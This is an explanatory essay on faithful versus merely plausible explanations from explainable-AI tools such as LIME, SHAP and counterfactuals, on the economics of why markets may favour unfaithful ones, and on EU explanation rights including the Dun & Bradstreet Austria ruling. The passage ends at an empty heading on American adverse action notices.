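# Market incentives for plausible but unfaithful explanations in commercial AI products

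## What makes an AI explanation faithful or merely plausible?

Lenders, employers and hospitals use machine-learning models to score loan applicants, sort CVs and read scans. The most accurate models are often deep neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and no person can trace by hand how they turn an input into an output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to give reasons for these outputs, and vendors sell tools that attach such reasons to each one. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) notes that MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s, already had a component that explained its advice.

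In many current tools, one system makes a decision and a second algorithm then works out reasons for it, producing what researchers call a post-hoc explanation. These reasons don't have to match what the first system did, so researchers need the separate terms "faithful" and "plausible" for what people would ordinarily call "a good explanation".

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the usual definitions. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output (some papers call this "fidelity"). It is plausible if people find it convincing, so plausibility depends on the audience. For example, a medical explanation full of technical terms may persuade a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable*).

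### A loan refused by postcode

A lender's model might refuse every applicant from certain postcodes and use nothing else on the form. People in those postcodes earn less than average. When the model refuses one of them, the explanation tool gives the reason as "income too low". The applicant does earn little, so the loan officer sees nothing odd and sends the letter. But anyone with access to the model can test the explanation by running the application again. The model still refuses if the income is doubled, but approves if only the postcode is changed to one outside the set.

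The tool's stated reason, "income too low", was plausible but unfaithful, because the model had relied on postcode. "Postcode" would have been a faithful explanation, though the loan officer might have mistaken it for a bug. If the model had relied on income, "income too low" would have been both plausible and faithful. An explanation that cited the day of the week would have been neither plausible nor faithful.

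Faithful explanations sometimes look absurd, and these can be very useful. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of unseen examples right. Their tool showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. No human would give that as a reason, but from it the researchers learned that the 94% was worthless as a guide to performance elsewhere. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the general point that a model's true mechanism need not look sensible, and when it doesn't, a test that rewards sensible-looking explanations will give the faithful one a lower score.

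Martens and colleagues distinguish two questions an explanation might answer, "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". Low income may well cause missed repayments, which makes it a decent answer to the second question, but it is a false answer to the first if the system didn't use income in its decision.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation loses information by simplifying, so for some inputs it won't match what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never exist, and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs. They also hold that nobody can judge this by eye, since a person who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. Better decisions by users don't show that explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool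 that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the better-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, yet every explanation would be false. A test like rerunning the loan application can help, because it requires access to the model but no opinion about the reason.

### How the tools produce their reasons

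**LIME**, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper, treats the model as a sealed box. It makes many altered copies of one case by switching parts of the input off at random (words in a text, patches in an image), records the model's output for each copy, and gives more weight to copies close to the original. It then fits a short linear formula to those results, and the weights in the formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

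ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where f is the real model, g a candidate formula, L the error of g as an imitation of f, πₓ the weighting around the case x, and Ω a penalty for complexity. So faithfulness is part of the objective, but only near one case and only as far as a short linear formula can reach. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may bend too sharply, even close to the case, for any such formula to be faithful. Their proposal was to measure the fit on the altered copies and show that figure to the user.

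**SHAP** borrows from game theory, where a Shapley value is one player's share of a joint payoff. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players and the model's output as the payoff. For every subset S of the other inputs, the method asks how much the expected output changes when input i joins, and takes a weighted average:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

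Here M is the number of inputs and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The scores add up to the difference between the model's actual output and its average output. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive scoring meets three reasonable conditions, which gives SHAP much of its authority. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the result takes v as given, and that the choice of v has its own consequences. Exact Shapley values are also NP-hard to compute, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. Practical versions therefore approximate them, often by assuming that the inputs are independent.

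In the postcode loan example, the scores depend heavily on how v is defined. Suppose half of all applicants live in the refused postcodes, half have low incomes, and 80% of the low earners live in the refused postcodes. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the average output is 0.5. Lundberg and Lee define v by conditional expectation, so the expected output for an applicant known only to have a low income is 0.8. For a low earner from a refused postcode, income then scores ½(0.8 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.15, and postcode scores 0.35. Income gets 30% of the credit even though the model never uses it. The independence shortcut treats income and postcode as unrelated, so income scores 0 and postcode scores the full 0.5. That assumption is false for these applicants, but the resulting scores correctly show that the model uses only postcode. If a lender uses the conditional definition and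 keeps postcode off its list of printable reasons, income is the top reason left.

Explanations for images usually take the form of **saliency maps**, which are heat maps over the picture. Some methods compute a gradient for each pixel, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, which measures how sharply the output would move if that pixel changed slightly. Others cover regions and record how far the output falls. DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks that Lundberg and Lee place in the same family as SHAP, compares the picture x with a reference picture r and divides the difference f(x) − f(r) among the inputs. The user picks the reference, and changing it can change the map. Even an accurate map doesn't show what about the bright region mattered.

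**Counterfactual explanations** name a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. The tool typically searches for the nearest case x′ for which f(x′) differs from f(x). In an example from Martens and colleagues, a lender tells an applicant that the loan would have been approved with an income above $3,000. Such a statement is easy to check against the model, and "income too low" would have failed that check at once in the postcode case. The weakness is that one decision usually has many counterfactuals, so the lender can choose which to disclose. Martens and colleagues describe a lender that tells a woman she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a loan $100,000 smaller. The lender withholds a much shorter counterfactual that can be true of the same model, which is that she would have got the loan if she had been a man.

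**Rationales** are the reasons that a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes in ordinary sentences. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) illustrates three forms with a model that predicts from a review whether a customer will buy. The model can reason step by step towards the answer, list the words that most influenced it, or describe a change to the review that would have altered the prediction. No formula links any of these to the model's computation. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that introspection is unlikely, because the model writes the rationale by the same process as the answer and has no access to information about how it reached that answer. Asking for a rationale may also change the answer. Developers optimise these models for coherent and helpful text, which makes a rationale convincing whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer.

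The alternative to all five is an **interpretable model**, one simple enough to read directly. Lundberg and Lee wrote that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". If the lender used a scorecard that adds and subtracts points, anyone with the card could see that all the points come from postcode and none from income. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for such models on the ground that they give more faithful explanations than post-hoc methods can. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that somebody has to verify any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to weight its input words, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. Even a linear formula is too long to be readable if it has thousands of active inputs.

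### Who wants what from an explanation

A commercial explanation involves several parties. The vendor sells the tool, a buyer such as a bank or hospital runs it, and a regulator may inspect the results. The person affected by the decision seldom has any say in the purchase. Martens and colleagues describe the interests around such systems as partly competing.

The vendor wants the tool adopted but also wants to keep details of the model secret. A counterfactual explanation that cites a $3,000 threshold reveals the lender's income cut-off, and a rival with enough explanations could reconstruct the model, so the vendor has some commercial reason to withhold information. The buyer's managers want staff to use the system and customers to accept its decisions, while the buyer's engineers want to find errors. Regulators want documents that show compliance. In the United States, for instance, a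 lender must give a rejected applicant an adverse action notice with the main reasons. The applicant wants to know what happened, what to do about it, and whether there are grounds to object.

A plausible explanation is often enough to win acceptance or to justify a decision to a customer, but finding errors, contesting a decision and auditing for bias all require a faithful one. In the postcode case, the plausible explanation satisfies the loan officer and the manager. But the applicant spends a year raising an income that the model does not use, and an inspector looking for discrimination by neighbourhood finds letters that cite income. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation, and calls pursuing it an ethical issue. Martens and colleagues liken their warnings to *caveat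 emptor* ("buyer beware"), since whoever receives an explanation currently has to assess its quality.

### The case against judging explanations by plausibility

Researchers have often tested explanation methods for the wrong property, plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites a review of 312 papers that proposed new methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with at least one quantitative test, 62 tested for plausibility, the most common of twelve criteria. That review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), also says that researchers commonly show a few examples that look reasonable but may have been hand-picked.

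Plausibility in these tests means similarity between the machine's explanation and a human one. For a brain scan, it might be the share of highlighted pixels that fall inside a doctor's outline of the tumour. Jin and colleagues object that the outline records where the tumour is, whereas an explanation should show what the model did. Models make mistakes and pick up shortcuts, and explanations are meant in large part to expose them. Scoring explanations by their resemblance to the doctor's outline favours methods that hide these flaws.

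Defenders of judging AI explanations by their plausibility reply that people judge each other's explanations this way. Jin and colleagues answer that, among people, we assume the stated reason is related to the actual decision and that good reasons tend to go with good decisions. For software, someone has to demonstrate both. Another defence is that a heat map centred on the tumour suggests the model has learned the right features. That inference is sometimes fair, but it concerns the model rather than the explanation method. When a buyer compares several explanation methods on the same model, a better-looking map cannot mean that the model has improved.

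The harm comes from convincing explanations of wrong answers. If a more plausible method leads doctors to accept an extra 5% of the outputs of a model that is 90% accurate, a tenth of those extra acceptances will be errors. Jin and colleagues also compared 16 heat-map methods on tumour-grading networks that were about 89% accurate. The methods with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.84. This is weak evidence for the argument, because their definition of "misleading" requires high plausibility. Their data on doctors are stronger evidence. After adjusting for how easy each scan was, they found that doctors agreed with the AI 94% of the time when they rated its explanation plausible and 77% when they did not. However, doctors who already agree with a diagnosis may rate its explanation as more plausible, and the adjustment does not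 rule that out.

The most useful part of the paper is a small piece of mathematics about teams. Let the model be right with probability m and the doctor with probability h, and suppose the doctor accepts the model's answer with probability a, otherwise relying on an independent judgement. If plausibility has nothing to do with whether the model is right, the accuracy of the team is

t = a·m + (1 − a)·h

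which is an average of the two and can never beat the better one. With m = 0.9 and h = 0.8, ever more convincing explanations push the team towards 90%, at which point the doctor contributes nothing. Now suppose the explanations look convincing enough for the doctor to accept 95% of the model's right answers and only half of its wrong ones. The team reaches about 93%. An explanation earns its keep in this setting by looking bad when the model is wrong.

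Researchers disagree about whether to drop plausibility as a criterion for explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, retains it as a desirable property because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) calls it a prerequisite for an intelligible explanation. Jin and colleagues grant that familiar features make an explanation easier to follow, but deny that they are necessary, since a line of text can explain what an odd highlighted region shows. They would still measure plausibility after testing faithfulness, to see whether it rises and falls with the model's accuracy.

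## Why might a market favour plausible explanations over faithful ones?

A lender might buy an unfaithful explanation tool because it wants true reasons but can't tell which tools supply them. It might also buy one because it doesn't need true reasons, since a false reason mostly harms the applicant. Economists call the first problem hidden quality and the second an external cost, meaning a cost that falls on someone outside the deal. A free and reliable test of faithfulness would help only with the first problem, because a lender that doesn't care about true reasons wouldn't use it.

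### Buyers who cannot tell

Akerlof's (1970) classic account of hidden quality, *The Market for "Lemons"*, uses the example of used cars. Owners know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price, which reflects the quality of the average car. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

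Akerlof's example shows that this can destroy a whole market. Suppose quality x ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Every car is worth more to a buyer, so trade would benefit both sides. But at a price p, only owners of cars worth less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2, which is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer. That is less than the price, whatever the price is, so nobody buys. Akerlof concluded more generally that "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market". The cost of dishonesty therefore includes lost honest business as well as the losses of cheated customers.

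Akerlof's account of how good used cars leave the market applies to explanation tools only if two things are true. First, faithful tools must cost vendors more to provide, or faithful vendors would have no reason to leave. Second, vendors must know more than buyers about how faithful their tools are, which is doubtful. A vendor that has put a dashboard around LIME or SHAP may never have checked whether the scores are faithful to its customers' models. Akerlof noted that when both sides share the same estimate of quality, trade continues at a price that matches the expected quality. So if vendors and buyers were equally ignorant, faithful tools would not be driven out of the market, but vendors would not be rewarded for making their tools more faithful.

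The buyer of an explanation tool may never learn that its explanations are unfaithful, whereas the owner of a bad used car eventually finds out. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence good" for products whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase, unlike clothes, which shoppers can inspect before paying, or wine, which they can judge by drinking it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that economists use the term in two senses. A car owner doesn't know which repair the car needs, but notices if it still won't start. Someone who buys organic food knows what they want, but never learns whether they got it. Faithfulness is closer to the second case. A lender can use a tool for years, and every refusal letter will read sensibly whether or not the reasons are true.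 The lender could check by rerunning applications through the model, but that takes staff and time, and nothing in ordinary use prompts it to.

Dulleck and colleagues also ran a laboratory market with 936 participants to see what keeps sellers of credence goods honest. They switched four features on and off in every combination:

- liability, which obliged sellers to provide a good enough product
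- verifiability, which obliged sellers to charge for what they had actually provided
- reputation, which let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before
- competition, which let buyers choose among several sellers

In theory, either liability or verifiability should be enough to make the market efficient. In the laboratory, liability had a large effect, verifiability had almost none, and reputation had little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still often supplied too little.

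The participants were buying something like a car repair, so they could tell from their earnings whether it had worked. Buyers of explanation tools don't get that signal, so reputation should help them even less. The weak result for verifiability is also discouraging. Like a driver checking that a mechanic fitted a new part, a bank can confirm that its vendor installed SHAP, but not that SHAP was the right thing to install.

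Real markets for credence goods contain plenty of bad service, but they don't all end up like Akerlof's example. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews the field evidence. In one experiment, a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists. Fifty recommended treatment, and the other 130 gave honest advice although most patients could not have checked it. In undercover visits to garages, more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. In an audit of Indian insurance agents, as few as 5% recommended a suitable product. The extent of the problem therefore varies enormously between trades. Hidden quality makes unfaithful explanation tools likely, but we can't infer from it how common they are.

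### Buyers who can do without

An invented example shows how a fully informed buyer might still choose the unfaithful tool. The amounts are in thousands of dollars over the life of a contract.

Suppose a lender is choosing between two AI tools, and the one that gives faithful explanations costs 60 more. If someone exposes the other tool's explanations as unfaithful, the lender loses 2,000 in fines, legal fees and business. With a 1% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 0.01 × 2,000 = 20, which is less than the 60 saved, so the lender buys the cheaper tool. It would pay for faithfulness only if the chance of exposure were above 60/2,000, or 3%.

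If false reasons cost applicants 150 in total, through wasted effort and objections they never raise, the lender's calculation stays the same because it pays none of that. The faithful tool would be well worth buying for applicants and lender together, and a rule that made the lender cover the applicants' losses would lead it to choose that tool.

The same numbers show why the lender might not test. Suppose vendors charge one price for all tools and half of the tools are unfaithful. A lender that picks blindly has an expected loss of ½ × 20 = 10. A test that let it switch to a faithful tool is therefore worth at most 10, and less if the test makes mistakes or switching is inconvenient. If a proper test costs 15 in engineers' time, a sensible lender will skip it.

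If the chance of exposure rises to 5%, the market has a lemons problem. An unfaithful tool now carries an expected loss of 100, so the lender would gladly pay an extra 60 for one it knew to be faithful. But if it can't tell them apart and half are unfaithful, it will pay only 50 more than it would for a tool it knew to be unfaithful. That doesn't cover the faithful vendor's extra 60. Faithful vendors leave or cut corners, the share of faithful tools falls, and buyers offer even less. A test would be worth up to 50 here and could rescue the market. At a 1% chance of exposure, with faithful tools priced 60 higher, even a free test would not change the lender's choice.

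Buyers differ in how much of the harm from unfaithful explanations they bear themselves. A hospital suffers when a convincing explanation leads its doctors to accept a wrong diagnosis, so it has more reason to want faithful explanations than a lender that sends out refusal letters.

Faithful reasons can also cause disputes. In the postcode case, a letter that truthfully cited the applicant's neighbourhood would invite complaints and perhaps a discrimination claim. If such letters cost the lender 30 in extra disputes, the faithful tool becomes 90 more expensive in total, and the break-even chance of exposure rises to 4.5%. Even if the vendor charged nothing extra for faithfulness, the lender would still pay the 30 in disputes. The lender could instead use the faithful reasons to fix its model, but that also costs money.

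### Explanations as a sign of compliance

The chance of exposure depends on what judges and regulators choose to look at. American employment law is a discouraging precedent. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Many responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies, all of which outsiders could see. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) calls these "symbolic structures" and traces their influence from the workplace to the courts.

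*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes how courts come to accept structures such as grievance procedures as proof of compliance. Firms adopt the structures until they become standard practice. Employment lawyers reassure their clients that a grievance procedure will protect them, and later make the same argument to judges. Most federal judges have held senior posts in organisations and represented large ones as lawyers, so the argument sounds natural to them. Eventually judges treat the existence of the procedure as evidence that the employer did not discriminate, without asking whether the procedure works. Edelman calls this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the courts take their idea of compliance from the firms the law is supposed to control.

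*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly deferred to structures such as grievance procedures. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little power and when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motive. Krieger and colleagues later found in the same data that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on a structure without examining it. Some of that link may run the other way, since a judge who already believes the employer may cite its grievance procedure as a supporting reason, but the growth in deference over 35 years is harder to explain that way.

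A rejected loan applicant usually has little influence, and nobody can tell from a letter whether its explanation is faithful. An explanation tool, however, produces visible evidence: a bar chart on file for every refusal. If inspectors are satisfied that the chart exists, an unfaithful tool gives the lender as much legal protection as a faithful one, and the chance of exposure stays well below break-even. This is an argument by analogy, since the court cases were about personnel policies, not software.

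Privacy law provides a closer parallel. For *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and vendor executives, and concluded that "mere symbols of compliance are standing in for real privacy protections". The symbols included toothless training courses, audits and paper trails. Firms could also buy compliance as a product. According to ProMarket's *When We Outsource Privacy Compliance We May Undermine Privacy Protection*, a trade association profiled 51 privacy-technology vendors in 2017 and 192 in a later report. That growth shows strong demand for help with compliance, but not how much of that help was merely symbolic.

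Visible structures sometimes have real effects. Krieger and colleagues cite research on federal contractors whose agreements with the government set goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities. These agreements increased the number of women and minority managers, whereas diversity training and networking programmes did little. The agreements worked better because somebody held the firm to a measurable result. A lender could similarly be given a target for the share of refusal letters whose stated reason holds up when the application is rerun.

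### When the explainer has something to hide

A lender may have stronger reasons than saving money to give an unfaithful explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where the people who give and receive an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial settings, where their interests conflict. In a cooperative setting, developers debugging their own model have no reason to fool themselves, and a company that builds a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who will use it wants the most helpful explanation it can find. A loan refusal is adversarial because the applicant may use the bank's stated reasons to challenge the decision. The bank can foresee this, so it has an incentive to give reasons that nobody can contest and no incentive to give true insight into its model.

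Repeated dealings might keep the bank honest, because people come to trust an expert whose explanations keep turning out to be right, and wanting to keep that trust is a reason to be truthful. Bordt and colleagues point out that this fails when the exchange happens only once, or when the recipient cannot test what they are told. Both conditions apply to someone who receives a single refusal letter.

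The motive matters more because a single decision can have several possible explanations, as much of the paper shows. Bordt and colleagues ran four feature-attribution methods on one model's prediction for one person in a standard income dataset. Of the 12 inputs, SHAP gave a large weight to the first, while another method, DiCE, gave the most weight to the ninth. Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP explained them differently even for a case on which they agreed. SHAP also compares each person with a reference population, which the bank selects. In a constructed example with two groups of people, switching the reference from one group to everybody moved almost all of the weight from one feature to the other.

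Counterfactual explanations give a company at least as much choice over what to report. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. With that many options, a bank can try several respectable methods and, without lying, report the result that causes it the least trouble.

Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that a complicated model generally has no unique "true internal reason" for its decision. Not every stated reason is equally good, though, and they accept that an examiner who can query the model can check whether a reason is consistent with its decisions, as the rerun does in the postcode case. But many explanations would pass this check, and the bank can choose among them. They conclude that an examiner with this access should ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for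 example by comparing how it treats different groups. This seems right for a regulator, but it doesn't help the applicant, who has only the letter.

The experiments show opportunity and the motive is inferred from interests, but neither is evidence of what banks actually do. "No incentive" is also a little too strong, because a large enough penalty for exposure is an incentive. The argument has a bigger gap when applied to commercial tools, because Bordt and colleagues treat the firm that develops a system and the firm that uses it as a single party, on the ground that their interests typically align. When a hospital buys a tool from a vendor, the hospital and its doctors may be fully cooperative while the vendor mainly wants the sale. The hospital then wants faithful explanations but cannot easily recognise them, which is the lemons problem again.

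### Why firms might withhold free explanations

Competition might seem likely to solve this, at least where customers value explanations. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, built a model of two competing firms that sell an AI-based product such as a loan. A customer's benefit from buying is

u = V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

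V is the basic value of the product, q its quality, θ how much this customer cares about quality, and p the price. The last term is the customer's annoyance at a poorly fitting explanation. In that term, |x − e| is the gap between the kind of explanation that would suit the customer and the kind the firm offers, and t sets how much that gap matters. The depth of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). A shallow explanation might cover two of the eight factors behind a loan decision, and a deeper one might cover six. At ξ = 1 the annoyance disappears for everyone. Quality costs a firm βq², but explanations are assumed to cost nothing because LIME and SHAP are free software.

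Since customers like explanations and firms can give them away, one would expect full explanations everywhere. Mohammadi and colleagues find otherwise. Suppose the firms use different explanation methods and customers choose between them mainly by explanation. Without regulation, both firms then settle on

ξ = 1 − 1/(36βt)

which is always below 1. Partial explanations keep the firms different from each other. Each suits some customers better than its rival does, and can charge them for it. Full explanations would remove that difference and leave the firms to fight over price. The amount withheld may be modest, however. With βt = 1 the formula gives a depth of about 0.97, and with βt = 0.2 about 0.86.

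In the model, if customers choose mainly by quality, the depth of explanation does not affect prices or profits, so a firm has no financial incentive to explain more or less.

Requiring firms to provide some level of explanation generally raises total welfare (profits plus customers' benefits). But requiring full explanations can make everyone worse off, because price competition can push profits below zero and drive both firms out of the market. The later journal version, *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, judges policies by consumer surplus alone and reports that flexible rules do better than either full transparency or no regulation.

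Explanations in this model vary in depth, so a firm can say less than it knows, but it can't say anything false. The model therefore covers a lender that gives two true reasons and omits a third, but not one that cites income when its scoring model never used it. The customers are also borrowers, who can switch to the other firm, whereas the customer for an explanation tool is the lender.

Deception would probably change the results a good deal. If customers respond to how complete an explanation looks, a convincing false reason earns the firm as much as a true one, and the firm will use whichever is cheaper or less awkward. Competition over explanations would then reward plausibility, and an informed regulator would have to consider truth as well as depth.

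### Three rival hypotheses

These arguments leave three possibilities open. Under **selection against faithfulness**, faithful tools lose sales, either because faithfulness costs more or because the true reasons are awkward for the buyer. Under **indifference**, buyers ignore faithfulness, so a faithful tool sells as well as any other with the same price and appearance. Under **selection for faithfulness**, buyers find out which tools are faithful and pay extra for them, as engineers looking for errors in a model might.

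| Hypothesis | Prices | Testing | Product quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection against faithfulness | A faithful tool can't recover its extra cost, or sells less even at the same price | Buyers avoid tests, and vendors keep bad results quiet | Faithful tools disappear or become less faithful |
| Indifference | Prices bear no relation to faithfulness | Buyers rarely test, but don't object if others do | Faithfulness varies by accident, with no trend |
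| Selection for faithfulness | Buyers pay more for tools that pass a test | Buyers run tests or pay auditors, and vendors publish results | Unfaithful tools lose customers, and the average improves |

A lack of testing is consistent with both indifference to faithfulness and selection against it. A higher price for tools advertised as faithful doesn't establish selection for faithfulness, because buyers may be paying for the label. A better check is an experiment that offers buyers a faithful and an unfaithful tool at the same price and shows them the test results. Indifferent buyers would choose each about equally often, while buyers who find true reasons awkward would lean towards the unfaithful one.

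The main thing to find out is how much faithfulness costs vendors. Indifferent buyers do faithful vendors no harm if it costs nothing, but if it costs something, they choose the cheaper tool and drive faithful vendors out without ever thinking about faithfulness. The hypothetical lender facing a 1% chance of exposure is one such buyer. Free software doesn't remove the cost, because someone still has to be paid to check whether LIME or SHAP is faithful to a particular model.

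A single firm may also value faithfulness more for some uses than for others. A bank could pay well for faithful explanations for the team that checks its models, but buy the cheapest acceptable tool for its refusal letters. Average prices across the market would hide this difference, so a fair test would compare what the same buyers pay for each use.

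## Do the laws on explanation require faithful ones?

European and American law both require lenders to give rejected applicants the true reasons for a refusal. But applicants have no practical way to check those reasons, and the best-known European fines were for giving too little explanation rather than a false one. Job applicants get less protection than borrowers, and patients whose scans are read by an AI system get even less.

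### The €10 phone contract

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software makes a decision about them without meaningful human involvement. For years it was unclear whether that meant the reasons for their own result or a general description of the system. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required only aggregate weights, which show how much each factor counts across all cases, and that an Austrian federal court took a similar view. Accurate aggregate weights can still mislead the person asking, because a model may give income half of the weight overall even though credit history decided that person's case.

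The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Vienna court that later heard her case saw clear signs that this information was "contrary to the facts".

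A federal court had already ruled in CK's favor in 2019, finding that the agency had not explained enough. When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce that ruling, the city refused because it considered the agency's duty fulfilled, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling. She went back to court, and the Vienna judges asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling.

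The Court decided that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The agency must explain which of her data it used in a way she can understand, however complex its system is. Sending her a mathematical formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The Court suggested that the agency might instead tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different, which is a counterfactual explanation. It also said that the agency would have to explain why the score it sent her differed from the assessment it had actually used.

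This standard requires faithfulness, so in the postcode case, a letter that cited low income would break the law. But the Court did not require a complete explanation, so a lender that can choose among many true counterfactuals could still pick the least embarrassing one.

The Vienna judges had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the decision was based on the information she received. They warned that without this right, any company could give incorrect information. Their expert had listed what a check would require: the formula, CK's value for each factor, the ranges of data that receive the same value, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Court answered this question together with the others and did not include a right to verify in its answer.

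If a company says that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Vienna judges had asked whether the regulator or court should also verify that the company's explanation was accurate, but the Court's answer mentions only the balancing of interests. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need, so they can check an explanation, but the judgment doesn't require them to.

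In 2023, the Court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the GDPR by having a clerk routinely follow the score, and the agency that calculated the score can owe the explanation. If a person actually weighs the score against other evidence, the right to an explanation may not apply.

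### Which newer European rules are in force?

Two newer EU laws extend the right to an explanation. One is the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. If the applicant asks, the lender must give a "clear and comprehensible" explanation, including the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant can then respond and ask for a review.

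The directive doesn't explicitly require the explanation to be accurate. It would be odd for a court to accept a false one, though, particularly since the wording resembles the GDPR's and judges are likely to read the two together. Górski, who wrote before the directive applied, complains that its key terms are vague. "Logic" could mean anything from a note that the lender used AI to a full set of equations.

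The EU's AI Act contains two further duties for systems it classifies as "high-risk". Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for buyers to interpret their output, and to come with complete and correct instructions. The instructions should cover any features that help to explain an output, but Article 13 does not require the vendor to test whether those explanations match the model.

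Article 86 of the AI Act lets people affected by a decision ask the system's buyer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*. An employer might comply by truthfully saying that the software gave a candidate 42 points out of 100 and that recruiters rejected everyone below 50, without explaining why the software gave the candidate 42.

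In July 2026 the EU postponed part of the AI Act through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

However, Article 86 may have little practical effect for now. The rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in Section 1, which the EU did postpone. The amendment also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On a literal reading, an employer that uses a CV-sorting tool launched in 2026 may never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86 if the vendor doesn't significantly change the design. A court might read the exemption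 more narrowly, because the accompanying recital is mainly about giving vendors time to adapt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

If a vendor sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, the exemption also lets it keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements. A significant redesign would end the exemption, so a vendor with an unfaithful explanation feature could have a legal reason not to replace it.

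Article 86 will leave gaps even once it is fully effective. It applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so Górski concludes that it doesn't reach credit scoring, which the Consumer Credit Directive covers. It is also limited to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education. A system that reads medical scans normally counts as high-risk under a different annex, because it is a medical device. Its vendor will owe the hospital instructions under Article 13, but Article 86 gives the patient no right to an explanation. If a doctor makes the diagnosis, the GDPR is unlikely to help the patient either.

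### American adverse action notices

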